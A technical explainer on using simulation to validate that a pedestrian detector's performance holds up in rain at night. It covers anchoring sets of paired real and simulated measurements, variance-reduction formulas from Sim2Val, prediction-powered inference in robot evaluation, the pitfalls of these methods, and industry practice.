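Simulated tests count toward the claim only within the range that the real data cover. If the real measurements include rain of up to 20 mm per hour and pedestrians up to 50 m away, a simulated pass at 50 mm per hour doesn't count. The real data also have to cover combinations of conditions, because a distant pedestrian in heavy rain is a harder case than either distance or heavy rain alone. Ten distances and five rain rates, as in the Ingolstadt hall, make 50 combinations, so 100 real measurements would provide only two for each. A developer with real data for light rain at 50 m and heavy rain at 10 m, but not for heavy rain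 at 50 m, has not validated the simulator for the case that matters most.

Finally, the developer has to repeat the comparison after changes. Lambertenghi and colleagues list retraining the system, replacing a sensor model and modifying the vehicle as changes that can make earlier evidence obsolete. An update to the simulator can make it more realistic in some conditions and less realistic in others. They recommend working out which claims each change affects, rather than repeating every comparison or reusing all the earlier evidence.

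For a perception network, the developer can often repeat the comparison by running a new version of the detector on the stored real and simulated images, which takes computing time but no more nights on a test track. A new camera or new headlights would change the images, so they require new recordings. The stored images also stop being independent evidence once engineers use them to retrain the detector or to choose between versions. Changes on the road, such as new street lamps, are harder to notice than a new software version. Monitoring the camera data can help, but Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a general measure of change can miss the change that matters.

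### How real measurements correct the simulation

Real measurements can correct simulated results as well as check them. An anchoring set is a set of real measurements, each paired with a simulated one. For the claim about rain, one pair covers one pedestrian in one place, on a dry night and on a rainy one, both in reality and in a simulated copy. The developer calculates the real change $D$ in the share of frames in which the detector finds the pedestrian, and the simulated change $d$. The developer then runs many further cases in simulation only and estimates the average real change as

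$$\overline{D}_{\text{pairs}} + \beta\,(\overline{d}_{\text{further}} - \overline{d}_{\text{pairs}}).$$

The bars stand for averages, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the simulated difference. The real measurements give the basic estimate, and the simulation only adjusts it for whether the paired cases were more or less sensitive than usual. If the simulated rain is too mild by the same amount in every case, the error cancels inside the parentheses.

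Suppose the detector's average change on 100 pairs is −0.015 in reality and −0.005 in simulation, and its average change on 10,000 further simulated cases is −0.010. The paired cases were apparently a little less sensitive than usual. With $\beta = 1$, the corrected estimate is −0.015 − 0.005 = −0.020, compared with −0.010 from simulation alone.

The correction also makes the estimate more precise. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with $n$ pairs, $k$ further simulated cases and the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

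$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the real changes from case to case, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated changes. With real data alone, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. When $k$ is much larger than $n$, adding the simulation multiplies this variance by about $1 - \rho^2$. At $\rho = 0.7$ the factor is 0.51, so 100 pairs give the same variance as 100/0.51, or about 196, real cases without simulation. The table shows the equivalent number of real cases for 100 pairs at other correlations.

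| Correlation of the changes | 100 further simulated cases | 1,000 further cases | Unlimited further cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 105 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 132 | 180 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 168 | 379 | 526 |

The added precision can determine whether the detector passes. If the real changes have a standard deviation of 0.20, then 100 real cases alone give a 95% margin of ±0.039. In the example, the real change could be as low as −0.054, so the developer can't rule out a loss greater than the tolerance of 0.05. With the correction at $\rho = 0.7$, the margin shrinks to ±0.028. The largest plausible loss is then 0.048, which is within the tolerance, so the detector passes.

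A clean pass in simulation can make the correction useless. If the detector finds the same pedestrians in simulated rain as in simulated dry weather, every $d$ is zero. The simulated cases then give no information about which real cases are more sensitive, so the developer has only the real data to rely on. The detector's confidence may still change, however, and the developer can use that simulated change to predict the real change in detections. Luo and colleagues' formula allows the two sides of a pair to use different measures.

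### The correlation that counts

For an invariance claim, $\rho$ must be the correlation between real and simulated *changes* across cases. A correlation between scores is easier to find in the literature and usually higher, but it can't be used as $\rho$. The table gives invented pedestrian detection rates for four places.

| Place | Real, dry | Real, rain | Simulated, dry | Simulated, rain | Real change | Simulated change |
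|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, well lit | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Close, dark | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Far, well lit | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Far, dark | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The real and simulated scores have a correlation above 0.99 in both weather conditions, because the simulation reproduces how hard each pedestrian is to see. The average change is also −0.025 in both. But the correlation between the real and simulated changes is exactly zero, so the simulation can't predict where rain does harm, and more simulated cases would not make the estimate more precise.

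The correlation of 0.7 that Rosenzweig and colleagues found for cars and people doesn't fit the formula, because it compares scores on real and synthetic images without any change of weather. Using it would make 100 pairs worth 196 real cases, but if the correlation between the changes were only 0.2, they would be worth 104. Correlations across networks don't fit either, because the formula depends on how one network's losses vary from case to case.

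### What the method has achieved so far

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested the correction on real driving. They had 138 real drives through intersections, each with a reconstruction in an internal simulator, and 781 further simulated drives. They measured how close the car came to another vehicle. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the correction reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without simulation, the same precision would have required 807 real drives. Because the correlation was so high, the number of simulated drives was the main limit on precision. With unlimited simulated drives, the 138 pairs would have given the same precision as almost 14,000 real drives.

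A correlation as high as 0.995 is unlikely for the effect of rain on a detector. The simulator rebuilt each recorded scene, and the same driving software controlled the car in both versions, so the positions of the recorded vehicles probably determined most of the result. The distances are also scores, whereas the effect of rain is a change between two conditions.

The method helped much less in a second experiment, with a walking robot. The real and simulated errors in the robot's speed had a correlation of only 0.07, and 400 further simulated runs reduced the variance by only 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a small network that predicts the real error from the simulated one and the speed the robot was told to reach. The correlation rose to 0.62. They calculate that 145 pairs would then match 200 real tests, but this leaves out the 50 pairs used for training,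 so the saving is about five tests. A developer could avoid setting pairs aside for training by using pairs from related conditions. For example, a network trained on pairs from rainy evenings could be applied to rainy nights, as long as the relation between real and simulated changes is similar in both.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method called prediction-powered inference. Statisticians developed it for problems such as classifying galaxies, where people label a few images and a program predicts the labels of the rest. Here the simulator makes the predictions. The paper tests two networks that steer a robot arm to pick up objects, each with 60 pairs. For one network, the correlation between real and simulated success was 0.72, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by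 just over 25%. The formula from *Sim2Val* would give a reduction closer to half, partly because the paper uses wider intervals, which hold at the stated confidence for any number of pairs.

Results from their other network show that a correlation can depend heavily on which conditions are included. When they placed the objects in four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and simulation saved over 20% of the trials. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation saved no trials. The simulation distinguished the hard position from the easy ones, but it didn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy ones. Similarly, a correlation measured over all weather, from drizzle to cloudbursts, might disappear when only nights of moderate rain are included. The developer should calculate the correlation within the conditions that the claim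 covers.

Badithela and colleagues also raised the correlation without running more real tests. For each real trial, they ran the simulation from 20 slightly different starting positions and averaged the results, which removed some of the random variation. A developer could do the same for a detector by shifting the simulated camera or raindrops slightly between renderings.

Anchoring can also produce intervals that are too narrow. Luo and colleagues estimate the variance from the pairs, and with few pairs they can underestimate it. Badithela and colleagues tried this method on two versions of one simulator, with one version standing in for reality. As they added simulated cases, the intervals contained the true average less often. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a guide to the method, warns that errors also look too small if the same data are used both to build the predictor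 and to correct it. A developer who adjusts the simulated rain until it matches 100 real measurements therefore needs other measurements for the anchoring set.

The formula assumes that the real and simulated cases are random samples of the conditions in the claim, but developers often record the most interesting or dangerous scenes. It also applies only to averages, so it can't support a claim that rain *never* hides a pedestrian. The example uses the share of frames in which the detector finds each pedestrian because AP isn't a simple average over cases.

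### From finding faults to replacing real tests

When a simulation doesn't meet all five conditions, its results still have uses, and the easiest to justify is finding faults. The developer treats every simulated failure as a possible fault and checks it on real data. The simulator doesn't have to be right on average, as long as enough of the failures are real to make the checking worthwhile. Passes don't count as evidence in this use, and the failure rate doesn't estimate risk, because the developer was searching for failures.

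Using simulation to choose which real tests to run is more demanding, because the simulation then affects which cases never get a real test. Stocco and colleagues' method, for example, repeats only the simulated passes on which the network was least certain. Badithela and colleagues propose testing more often where the gap between simulation and reality is large. However, real tests chosen this way are not a random sample, so the developer can't put them in an anchoring set without correcting for how they were selected. The developer can also choose some of the real tests at random and reserve those for the anchoring set.

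Simulation can support an invariance claim only if it meets all five conditions and its results are used alongside real ones. Its main benefit is that it reduces the number of real cases needed. With a standard deviation of 0.20, estimating the average change to within 0.03 at 95% confidence takes about 171 real cases. With many additional simulated cases, it takes about 87 pairs of real and simulated cases at a correlation of 0.7, and about 32 at 0.9. Each pair requires real measurements in both dry weather and rain. Several frames of the same pedestrian count as one case because their errors are closely related.

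Using simulation to replace real tests altogether is the hardest use to defend. Without pairs, the developer can't measure the correlation or correct the simulation, and no number of simulated cases makes up for that. The best argument would come from earlier versions of the detector. Suppose the developer measured how much the gap changed between dry and rainy nights for 19 earlier versions. If the new version behaves like another random draw from the same group, there is a one in 20 chance that its gap changes more than all the others did.

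This reasoning is a simple form of conformal prediction, which Lambertenghi and colleagues mention as one way to predict agreement between simulated and physical tests. It fails if the new version is fundamentally different from the earlier ones, for example if it has a new architecture or is the first to train on simulated rain. Successive versions of one detector are also so similar that 19 of them may amount to only a few independent examples. A developer could reasonably use this reasoning to postpone a real test after a small update, but would need new pairs of simulated and real tests for a new design.

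Industry practice also ties simulation to a limited purpose. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, NVIDIA's documentation for its Halos SAFE program and a framework from the car supplier Bosch both tie the assessment of a simulation to the claim and decision it supports. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, links its collision-avoidance scenarios and pass criteria to a defined objective. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, accepts some virtual tests but combines them with physical checks. Its procedure allows the simulated car to use idealized perception, so a pass can't support a claim about how a detector performs on a rainy night.
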